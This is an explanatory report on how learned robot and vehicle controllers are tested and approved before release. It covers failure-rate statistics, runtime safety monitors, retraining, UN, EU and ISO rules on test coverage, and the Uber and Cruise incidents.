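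Even a good estimate depends on the operational profile. If soapy floors make up 3 percent of real use instead of 1 percent, the hospital robot's failure rate is 0.6 percent instead of 0.2 percent. The estimate is also for the simulated robot, not the real one. To correct for this, the testers could repeat a random selection of the trials on real floors, including soapy ones, and apply the SureSim correction, multiplying each difference between the real and simulated results by the weight of its trial.

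## How have learned controllers been approved for real machines?

Boston Dynamics added a trained network to the walking controller of Spot, its four-legged robot, and tested the new controller in both simulated and real trials before sending it to customers (Boston Dynamics, 2024, *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*). The company has since released newer Spot software, including version 5.0 in May 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*.

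### What the network decides

Spot's earlier controller used model predictive control, which predicts what will happen next from a physical model of the robot and picks the best movements. The software compared dozens of predictions in less than a millisecond, each for a different plan of steps, and used a scoring function to choose one. Robots with this controller fell on average once in hundreds of hours. But making so many predictions used much of the onboard computer's processing power, and changing the scoring function to prevent one kind of fall could make the robot perform worse in other situations.

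In the new version, a network trained by reinforcement learning takes over the part of the strategy that was hard to program, so Spot no longer has to run many predictions in parallel. The model-based controller still does the part it already handled well. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split, with a network choosing the pattern of steps and a model-based controller working out the movements.

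The invented hospital robot's network commands all twelve motors directly, which makes the robot harder to approve than one with a mixed design, where the network only influences the steps. In a mixed design the network can still choose badly, but a model-based controller limits what reaches the motors. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that this design largely keeps the limitations of the physical model. Miller and colleagues built the first controller for Spot in which a network does all the control, and the robot ran more than three times as fast with it as with the standard controller.

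### From simulation to a fleet of robots

Boston Dynamics trained the network in over a million simulations with random stair sizes, terrain and floor friction. The reward favoured following commands without falling or bumping into things. This training produces a controller that does better on average in simulation, and the company treats its performance on real robots as a separate question.

The first tests were simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty. For example, engineers lowered the friction to find the slipperiest floor that Spot could cross reliably. The result depends on what "reliably" means, as these invented figures for the hospital robot show:

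| Friction | Old controller: falls in 1,000 runs | New controller: falls in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 60 |

If the hospital accepts up to 5 falls, the new controller extends the limit from 0.4 to 0.3, and if it accepts up to 100, from 0.3 to 0.2. Testers who look only for the limit also assume that every easier floor is safe, which is a strong form of the uniformity hypothesis. Lin and colleagues found isolated failures that show this assumption can be wrong.

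The engineers also checked that the new controller had not become worse in hundreds of scenarios that the old one handled well. Suppose the old controller succeeds in 99 percent of runs in one scenario and the new one in 98 percent. Testers would need about 1,800 runs of each controller to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For 300 scenarios, that comes to about 1.1 million runs, which is feasible only in simulation. Even if the two controllers performed equally well, the new one would appear worse by chance in about 15 of the 300 scenarios.

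Once the simulated results met its standards, the company put the controller on an internal fleet of Spot robots. The robots run day and night for a total of over 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to about twelve robots running nonstop. They walk indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floor materials, and in simulated weather. Engineers review the logs and, where they can, recreate falls in simulation to use in training or testing.

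Boston Dynamics doesn't publish the standards for simulated results, the list of scenarios, or the rule for ending the fleet tests. It says only that a controller is ready after "thousands of hours of simulated and on-robot runtime", without saying how many of those hours were on robots. The company may have precise internal criteria, but an outsider can't tell how close the controller came to failing them.

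### What 2,000 hours a week can show

The zero-failure bound also applies to hours of operation, if events are independent and occur at a constant rate. The table shows how long the fleet would need at 2,000 hours a week. The times are this report's calculations, not Boston Dynamics' targets.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Hours without an event | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one event per 1,000 hours | about 3,000 | a week and a half |
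| Less than one per 10,000 hours | about 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| Less than one per 100,000 hours | about 300,000 | 2.9 years |
| Less than one per million hours | about 3 million | 29 years |

Ordinary falls are too common for even the first row, because robots that fell once in 300 hours would fall about ten times in 3,000 hours. But frequent events make two controllers easy to compare. In four weeks, the fleet would have about 27 falls with the old controller and about 13 with one that was half as likely to fall. The old controller would have less than a 1 percent chance of having so few falls by luck. A month is therefore enough to show that falls have become much rarer, but it would take the fleet decades to show that serious injuries are as rare as one in a million hours.

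The unit of measurement matters too. GretAi's *Boston Dynamics Releases Updated Spot Variant for Research Purposes* (2024), a repost of a news story about a company talk, reports an average of one fall per 50 kilometres. A robot walking at one metre per second covers that distance in about 14 hours, rather than hundreds. Both figures could be right if the robots stand still most of the time, or if the figures come from different robots or conditions. Customers' robots walk nearly the circumference of the Earth every three months, so at one fall per 50 kilometres they would fall about 800 times. The hospital should ask for falls per hour of walking, because the hours a robot spends waiting at a nurses' station provide little evidence.

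The total also doesn't show how the hours are split among situations. If the fleet spread its time evenly over the hospital's 200 cells, each would get ten hours a week, and collecting 3,000 hours in every cell would take almost six years.

Spot's release also depended on two conditions that don't hold for the hospital robot. First, Boston Dynamics had an earlier controller with a long record, so it could check whether the new one was better. A manufacturer releasing its first robot has to decide what is good enough without that comparison. Second, Spot was intended for a different use. An older user guide, which ManualsHive hosts as *Boston Acoustics SPOT User Manual*, requires people to stay at least two metres away and warns that Spot may sometimes fall. Patients in a hospital corridor will often be closer than that.

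### Limiting the network with a monitor

Instead of relying on tests of the network alone, engineers can let a safety monitor override it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analysed this design for a hypothetical flight test in which a network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The network would have three safeguards:

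- A filter changes its commands if they would bring the aircraft too close together or take its own aircraft out of the permitted airspace.
- A second monitor hands control to a human pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on variables such as speed or roll.
- The pilot can take over at any time.

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the network asked for. What it permits depends on the remaining safety margin h, such as the distance to the other aircraft minus the smallest allowed distance. In a simple version, the margin may shrink only at a limited rate:

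rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

Here a is a constant that the designers choose. Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and a is 1 per second. If someone is standing two metres away, the margin is 1.5 metres and the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s. At one metre it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 metres it may not approach at all. If the network commands 1.2 m/s, the filter allows it at two metres and reduces it to 0.5 m/s at one metre.

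The filter works even if the network has learned to make the robot walk straight at people, but only if the robot measures the distance correctly and slows down as quickly as the filter's design assumes. Testers therefore need less evidence about the network's commands and more about the sensors, the limits and the switch between controllers.

Hobbs and colleagues show this shift in detail. For each signal in the system, they asked what could happen if it was wrong, missing, early or late, then wrote requirements to prevent any resulting harm. The table gives the number of these requirements for five of the signals, grouped by the part that sends them.

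| Sender | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 | send a default value after a fault |
| Filter | 16 | check that its inputs are reasonable |
| Switch between filter and pilot | 9 | give the pilot control after a fault |
| Aircraft sensors | 3 | keep the same time as the other parts |
| Pilot | 5 | keep the other aircraft in sight |

Only one of the network's five requirements concerns what it has learned. Under that requirement, the network must be trained with penalties for breaking limits, with a filter in place, or both. The requirements are at an early stage, and their number doesn't measure the testing effort, but most concern parts that people designed and can inspect. For example, one part might send a speed in feet per second when the next uses knots, or the pilot might switch the filter back on when the aircraft is already outside its airspace. Engineers can test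 such cases with the usual methods for written code, including branch coverage.

Designers still have to anticipate the dangers. The filter does not account for the turbulent air behind the leading aircraft, so Hobbs and colleagues leave that danger to the pilot. The hospital robot has no pilot, so only the network can handle dangers missing from its monitor's list.

A monitor can also make rare accidents easier to assess:

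accident rate = how often the monitor has to act × how often it fails when it has to act

Suppose the hospital robot's network needs the monitor to intervene less than once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails less than once in 1,000 interventions. Accidents of this kind then happen less than once in 100,000 hours. Proving this directly would take about 300,000 hours without an accident. Proving the two claims separately would take about 300 hours without an intervention and 3,000 successful interventions. Testers can stage these interventions by making the robot approach a dummy. If each claim has 95 percent confidence, the combined claim has at least 90 percent. But the staged interventions must be as difficult for the monitor as real ones, and the monitor must cover every way such an accident can happen.

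### A monitor on a jet

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter jet modified for testing new control software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on five flights in September 2024 in which a monitor called Guardrails had to keep the jet within limits while a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The flights therefore tested the monitor but not a learned controller.

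Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. The software continually predicts what would happen if the jet began this turn now, and calculates the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the predicted margin and β sets how early the monitor acts. With β = 1, the backup has a 5 percent share at a margin of 3 and 37 percent at a margin of 1. It takes over completely when the margin reaches zero. In theory, this keeps the jet within its limits for almost any source of commands, including a network, if the aircraft model is accurate.

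The jet completed all 14 planned tests, and Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent. It stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both limits, and it kept out of a forbidden area even when the pilot steered towards it. But the acceleration the pilot felt exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its own commands within the limits, but the real jet responded in a more complicated way than the model. All the tests would therefore pass if the oracle checked commands, but some would fail if it checked measured acceleration.

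Near the altitude limits, the jet also bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Stronger intervention would reduce this but leave the pilot less control. Guardrails already started intervening fairly far from the lower limit, so making it more cautious would restrict more safe flying.

Fourteen passes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 19 percent, even if the tests were a random sample of flights. The passes are stronger evidence than that because the pilot was looking for weaknesses. But the formal guarantee depends on the model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The small violations show that such simplifications can matter.

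### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

The jet can hold its backup turn for a long time, and a wheeled robot can usually brake and stand still, but a legged robot has to keep its motors powered to stay upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of Spot's developer documentation, warns that the robot will drop if its motors suddenly lose power.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers two kinds of software stop. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other lets the robot try to stop and sit down first. The second is gentler, but it requires working motors, enough space and enough balance. Testers need to find out from which postures and speeds the robot can sit down safely, so this backup manoeuvre also has to be tested across a range of the robot's states.

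Stopping also takes space. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, for another four-legged robot, tells users to allow about one metre on flat ground and more on slopes or uneven floors. Suppose the hospital robot walks at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows evenly to a stop over one metre, which takes two seconds. In that time the robot travels 1.2 metres, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 3.1 metres. The monitor would have to act while they are still more than four metres apart for the robot to be standing still when they meet. In a busy corridor, the robot might then stop too often to make its deliveries.

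The stop system's settings also need testing. Spot's stop service requires one or more computers to confirm regularly that they can still reach the robot, and it cuts power to the motors if a confirmation is late. The programmer chooses the time limit, which for one type of connection can be as long as 65,530 seconds, so the robot could keep walking for about 18 hours after losing contact. Since version 3.3, programmers can also operate the robot without this service.

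For the hospital robot, a monitor is most useful against dangers that it can detect early and that slowing down would prevent, such as approaching a patient or an open staircase. It protects much less against a slip, because the best response may be a quick corrective step, which the walking network would have to produce. The evidence about falls therefore still has to come from tests of the network.

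### Does approval survive retraining?

Retraining changes the weights, so the new version needs its own failure-free hours. If a company retrained its controller every six months and tested each version on a fleet the size of Boston Dynamics', it could collect about 52,000 hours per version. Even with no accidents, those hours would support only the claim that the accident rate is below one in about 17,000 hours. Customers' robots would add hours, but only after release.

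Robots that learn during use have no fixed version to test. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) gives the personal view of a test engineer at Figure. For robots that ask people for corrections, Kolhar recommends testing whether the robot recognises when it is uncertain and whether it learns safely from each correction. If robots share what they learn, testers must also check the shared updates, because one manipulated update could affect the whole fleet.

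Retraining can also make a controller worse in some situations while its average performance improves. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, found a similar pattern during initial training. They compared checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at different points in one training run. The networks learned to control robot arms from human demonstrations.

For each starting position, the researchers measured how often the robot succeeded in a single try and how often it succeeded at least once in several tries. The second figure shows whether success is still possible from difficult starts. The paper calls this "coverage", but it describes the controller's abilities and has nothing to do with how thoroughly anyone has tested it. An invented example with two starting positions shows how the measures can disagree:

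| Version | Success from easy start | Success from hard start | Average | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Later | 100% | 4% | 52% | 67% |

In simulation, average success often kept rising after the chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts had begun to fall. The networks became more reliable where they were already good and lost some ability in harder conditions. If the hospital looked only at the average, it might replace a robot that can handle damp ramps with one that is worse on them but slightly better everywhere else. Boston Dynamics' comparison of hundreds of scenarios can catch such a loss if it includes the affected scenario.

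The researchers also tested a real robot arm on pushing a T-shaped block into place. They trained its network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and compared the version from epoch 46 with the final one. Each version made five attempts from each of 20 starting positions. The earlier version did 10 percent better on single attempts and 20 percent better at succeeding at least once in five. With only 100 attempts per version, the first difference could be due to chance, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

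New demonstrations can change a controller even if they come from the same source. Sun and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task. The networks' predictions for new inputs became more alike at first, then less alike as each network fitted its own data more closely. The networks controlled arms that copy people, and a walking network trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason for the hospital to test the exact version it will use, even if another version from the same training run has passed.

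### Can old tests check a new controller?

Testers could save work by reusing the tests that an earlier version failed. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests carry over to other controllers. They trained more than 100 controllers for each of four simple Atari-style games. They used MDPFuzz to search for situations in which one strong controller failed, then tested 20 others in those situations.

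| Game | Average failure rate of other controllers | Tests that at least one controller passed |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | 74% |
| Breakout | 24% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | 38% |

In Breakout, the other controllers passed about three quarters of the tests that the first one had failed, although they had not learned from its failures. If a retrained robot passes three quarters of the tests its predecessor failed, this may therefore show only that it fails in different places. In Space Invaders, the tests that one controller had failed were much better at exposing problems in others, but no controller passed most of these tests, so it may be impossible to pass many of them.

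To get more useful tests, Betten and colleagues ran each candidate test on 15 controllers. They rejected tests that all 15 failed and preferred those that most failed. They also grouped the tests by how the controllers behaved and kept only the hardest in each group, so that the set would not consist of many versions of one problem. The average failure rate of the other 20 controllers was about 5 to 17 percentage points higher on these sets than on tests chosen using one controller, depending on the game. Using more controllers made the tests harder, but each additional controller helped less and added the same amount of computation.

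Sorting the tests had mixed effects on variety. Compared with a set chosen only for difficulty, the sorted set led controllers through about 13 times as many different states per test in Space Invaders, but slightly fewer in Breakout. The games are much simpler than walking, and a test counted as failed only if the game ended within ten steps, so the results may not apply to a stumble that builds up over several seconds.

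The hospital could keep a fixed set of difficult tests to check whether a new version of the controller has lost an ability. It would also need fresh random trials to estimate the failure rate and a fresh search for failures, because the new version may have weaknesses that no earlier version had.

More of the evidence for a monitor can still apply after the network is retrained, because the monitor's code doesn't change. But the accident rate also depends on how often the monitor has to intervene. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 interventions with either network. If the old network needed an intervention every 100 hours and the retrained one needs one every ten, accidents rise from one in 100,000 hours to one in 10,000.

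## What do laws and standards require before release?

Boston Dynamics chose its own release criteria for Spot's controller, and most laws and technical standards leave that choice to the manufacturer. They require the manufacturer to set targets, justify them and show that the product meets them, but do not say what the targets should be. The most detailed rules are for driverless vehicles. They don't apply to the hospital robot, which counts as machinery in the EU, but they show how a regulator can require test coverage for a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

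### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, with largely the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start adopting all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

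Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) predicted that this would take about a month, but the text was still a draft in the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, and individual countries can decline to apply it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicts that the EU will soon make the regulation part of vehicle approval. Manufacturers would then need approval under it to sell cars in the EU that can do all the driving, even if only in some conditions.

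Under both texts, a manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, which outsiders audit
- write a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human
- support the safety case with virtual, track and road tests
- monitor the vehicles in service and report serious events.

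A session report from March 2026, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), records that the drafters chose to rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric". One reason is that different vehicles face very different situations. A fixed set of tests would be too broad for a lorry that drives itself only on motorways and too narrow for a city taxi.

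Authorities can still run their own tests. According to the draft guidance, they can take scenarios from the safety case and test the vehicle inside, at the edge of, or outside its operational design domain.

### What the UN text requires on coverage

Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The safety case must give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD means operational design domain). Assessors then judge whether the virtual, track and road tests together provide sufficient coverage. The tests must include foreseeable conditions at and beyond the limits of the domain. For the hospital robot, which has to manage ramps of up to five degrees, this would mean testing it on ramps of five and six degrees and checking what it does when someone leaves the door to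 a staircase open.

According to an annex, manufacturers can measure coverage of both the scenarios used in a test and the abilities the vehicle demonstrates in it. These two measures roughly match Alexander and colleagues' large-scale and small-scale situation coverage.

The quoted paragraphs give no number for "reasonable" or "sufficient". One manufacturer could aim to test all of 32 broad situations and another 90 percent of 65,536 detailed ones, and the assessor would have to decide whether either was enough. Foretellix also claims that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but this isn't in the paragraphs it quotes, and road tests are one of the three kinds of test the regulation requires.

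The UN's guidance document is meant to help with such judgments, but it is also a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the changes that the European Commission and others proposed in spring 2026. One lists four things against which assessors can evaluate coverage:

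- the environment in which the vehicle operates
- the abilities it needs
- the types of scenario
- the traffic rules.

Assessors should also consider how these depend on each other, and a footnote warns that none of the four is enough alone.

Another proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number. The Commission removed an earlier version's reference to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A separate proposal encourages such calculations for the number of test participants, and adds that they shouldn't all be engineers, so the Commission may have moved the statistics to where it thought they fitted best. But neither proposal's summary mentions a minimum number of trials per scenario, so a manufacturer could cover its whole list with one trial per scenario.

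The group drafting the guidance on testing dropped its explanation of how to analyse which situations are critical, because members could not agree on any of the options (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). The guidance will not be binding. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to state that its examples are not compulsory and that assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits.

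This flexibility has a drawback, because countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals. If one authority accepts a lower coverage target than the others, a manufacturer can get approval there and sell the vehicle in the other countries too.

Two other proposals address problems that also affect learned robot controllers. One would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulator they use (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The other, from the engineering association SAE, would require a manufacturer whose system helped cause a collision during testing to show, before approval, how the final version deals with the cause. Fixing a trained network will often mean retraining it, so the manufacturer would also need to test the new version.

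China has gone further than the UN text. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules would build on the draft and add more detail. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### An EU rule with numbers

The EU already has a rule that contains numbers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) binds manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles that work in a fixed area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The European Commission has since amended it, and the figures here are from the original text.

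Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and derive their test targets from them. A footnote suggests an overall risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure bound, supporting this figure with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles driving day and night. The figure can serve as a safety target, but no manufacturer can demonstrate it on the road before release.

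Other numbers apply to single scenarios, where testers can check them in minutes. For example, if another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the vehicle is closing the gap, β is its maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it takes to start braking, and τ is the time it then takes to reach full braking. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. If the gap is closing at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, who could fall if it braked hard, the limit is based on much gentler braking and is 3.63 seconds.

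If the other vehicle leaves less time than this, the rule does not require the automated vehicle to avoid the collision. The formula separates tests that a controller should pass from tests that may be impossible. A similar rule could work for the hospital robot. Suppose it walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and then slows by 0.5 m/s every second. Ignoring the short time it needs to reach full braking, the formula gives 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 seconds, or 1.2 metres at that speed. The robot should avoid a bed that stops 1.3 metres ahead, but testers could not expect it to stop for one at 1.1 metres.

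The formula defines a pass, so it works as an oracle, but it doesn't determine how many passes are enough. The regulation also requires manufacturers to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations. They must document their method and should not limit themselves to values already in databases. The regulation doesn't set a required percentage of test coverage for these scenarios either.

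### Machinery law and the frozen network

The hospital robot falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and binds manufacturers who sell machinery in the EU. They can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess safety components, and systems built into a machine, that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform a safety function.

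The manufacturer therefore has to decide whether the walking network performs a safety function, the regulation's term for a protective measure that reduces a risk. A network that detects patients and slows the robot down would clearly qualify. The walking network is harder to classify because it mainly moves the robot, but one bad step could make the robot fall on someone.

Even if the network performs a safety function, people disagree about whether its behaviour is "self-evolving" when its weights are fixed after training. In the narrow reading, the term covers only systems that continue to learn in use. The drafting history supports this reading, because the Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered all software that ensures safety functions, including AI, and lawmakers replaced this with the narrower wording. In the broad reading, the term also covers networks whose behaviour evolved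 only during training. The regulation requires the outside assessment partly because such systems are opaque and depend on data, and both remain true when the weights are frozen.

Although the narrow reading is closer to the rule's wording, the broad one better serves its purpose. Freezing a network makes it easier to test, but if the manufacturer releases a retrained version every six months, the network still changes over the robot's life. Under the narrow reading, that manufacturer might never need an outside assessment of the network, because each version is frozen while in use. A hand-written safety monitor is outside this category under either reading because it contains no machine learning.

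The Machinery Regulation sets no number for test coverage. For high-risk systems, which include AI safety components that need an outside assessment, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to choose metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test against them. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose. As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to products such as machinery from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

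### What technical standards add

Standards bind nobody on their own, but laws, contracts and courts often refer to them. These four are the most relevant to learned controllers:

| Standard | Written for | What the manufacturer has to show | Number for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | road vehicles | the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable | manufacturer sets targets |
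| UL 4600 | autonomous vehicles and similar products | a complete safety case, with independent assessment | none, and no pass/fail criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | safety requirements for the AI and its data, with evidence that it meets them | manufacturer sets targets |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | industrial robots | protective functions work and contact with people stays within limits | none, but limits on force and pressure |

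ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when no part is broken, as when the hospital robot's height map shows a shiny floor as a hole. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, such as a damp ramp, engineers improve the design and test it until the risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they search for new scenarios and collect enough varied experience to argue that those still undiscovered are rare. A Good-Turing estimate could support that argument. Before release, the manufacturer compares the results with its own acceptance criteria, which could require, for example, that the robot cause no more harm than the porters and trolleys it replaces.

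A related standard, ISO 34505, describes how to evaluate test scenarios for automated driving. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard includes criteria for how well test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain.

The limits in ISO 10218 are easy to check, because a tester can measure how hard a robot arm presses against a sensor. But meeting them doesn't show whether a robot controlled by a neural network will put its foot in the right place when it walks. Many safety rules for industrial robots also assume that a machine is safe once it has no power, which isn't true of a legged robot. In 2025 an ISO working group was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. That standard is for industrial sites, where workers have training and access is restricted, so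 the manufacturer of a hospital robot would need further arguments that it is safe around patients on crutches.

### Should regulators set the number?

In comments to the US road safety agency, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry group, supported adopting the global regulation but complained that it doesn't define "sufficient" validation. The group said manufacturers would risk an open-ended duty to test "with no defined threshold for completion". US law also requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, because manufacturers have to determine for themselves whether their vehicles comply. The group warned against writing the comparison with a careful human driver into law too early, since researchers are still working out how to measure it. It wants the agency to first develop measurable, scenario-based criteria with industry.

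Fixed numbers would make approvals comparable. An authority could reject a vehicle that missed the threshold without winning an argument about what is reasonable, and a manufacturer couldn't look for a more lenient authority. The manufacturer would also know when it had finished testing. With a safety case, the outcome depends more on the skill of the assessor, who may have far less data and computing power than the manufacturer.

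The main objection to a coverage threshold is that a manufacturer can reach it without making the product safer. In the invented bed scenario, doubling the tolerances reduces the tests needed for full coverage from 960 to 120 without changing the robot. To prevent this, a law that required 95 percent coverage would also have to specify the list of situations, the tolerances and how coverage is counted. It would need separate rules for hospitals, warehouses and roads, and any mistake in the list would become part of the law.

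Manufacturers can also raise test coverage by excluding difficult conditions from the operational design domain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define the domain precisely, because a loose definition requires more testing. That also gives them a reason to define it narrowly. A narrow domain is safe only if the vehicle detects when it has left it, which is why the UN requirement for tests beyond the boundary matters.

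Numerical limits are easiest to defend when a single trial can show whether the product meets them, as with contact force or time to collision. Regulators can set those limits now. For failure rates and coverage, they could standardise the test method before setting required values. They could require every manufacturer to draw trials at random from a published operational profile, report an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence, and include all failed attempts. A hospital could then compare two robots by falls per hour of walking, even if their manufacturers had chosen different targets.

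## Why fix the criteria before deployment and not after an incident?

Most laws let manufacturers choose their own targets, so a manufacturer could release its robot first and write the criteria once it knows what goes wrong. The case against waiting is based partly on arithmetic and partly on the records of three companies that changed their driverless cars after incidents on public roads.

### Ten attempts at the same test

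A controller that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test on a single attempt. Suppose the hospital robot fails the test, and the manufacturer retrains it and tries again with 299 new trials. If every new version is as flawed as the first, then

chance that at least one of k versions passes = 1 − (1 − 0.0495)ᵏ

This gives 40 percent for ten versions and 64 percent for twenty. The hospital sees a robot with a faultless record and may never hear of the nine versions that failed. This can happen even when the manufacturer is honest, because most development works by testing until something passes.

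The parties can prevent this by agreeing beforehand how to divide the 5 percent among the attempts. One way is to give the first attempt half of it and each later attempt half as much as the one before:

| Attempt | Permitted chance of passing by luck | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 505 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 574 |

The permitted chances add up to at most 5 percent, however many versions the manufacturer submits, but somebody has to count the attempts from the start. Private rehearsals do no harm as long as the official trials are new and the manufacturer can't discard an official series that went badly.

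A manufacturer can also change the oracle, the rule that decides which trials count as failures, after seeing the results. Suppose that in 299 trials the robot arrives late once, makes a patient step aside twice, and falls once on a floor that was wetter than planned. The limits below have 95 percent confidence.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
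| All four events | 4 | 3.0% |
| Everything except lateness | 3 | 2.6% |
| Only falls | 1 | 1.6% |
| Only falls, and the testers replace the trial on the wet floor with one that passes | 0 | 1.0% |

A reasonable person could defend any of these rules, so testers should choose one before they see the results. The X-62A jet's perfect score also depended on the choice of oracle, the rule for deciding whether a test passed.

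### What three companies added afterwards

Criteria written after an accident tend to describe that accident. The official descriptions of the three faults below don't identify which parts of the software were trained, so they are better evidence of how companies set requirements than of how learned controllers fail.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of risks contributed (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

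The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out where she was heading. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Software that labels objects usually contains trained networks, but this omission looks more like a decision by engineers than a result of training.

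Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters but had not prepared its software for them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. In this simulation, it recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking in time. Passing this one scenario doesn't show how the car would respond to someone crossing faster or from behind a parked van. Uber also made broader changes, such as keeping the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on during tests, which also helps in situations unlike the one in Tempe.

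Cruise made a narrower correction after one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian to the side of a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023 (Fortune, 2023). NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the collision detection system could make the car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. This could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise's description doesn't mention any earlier test of that situation. The company recalled 950 cars, and the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

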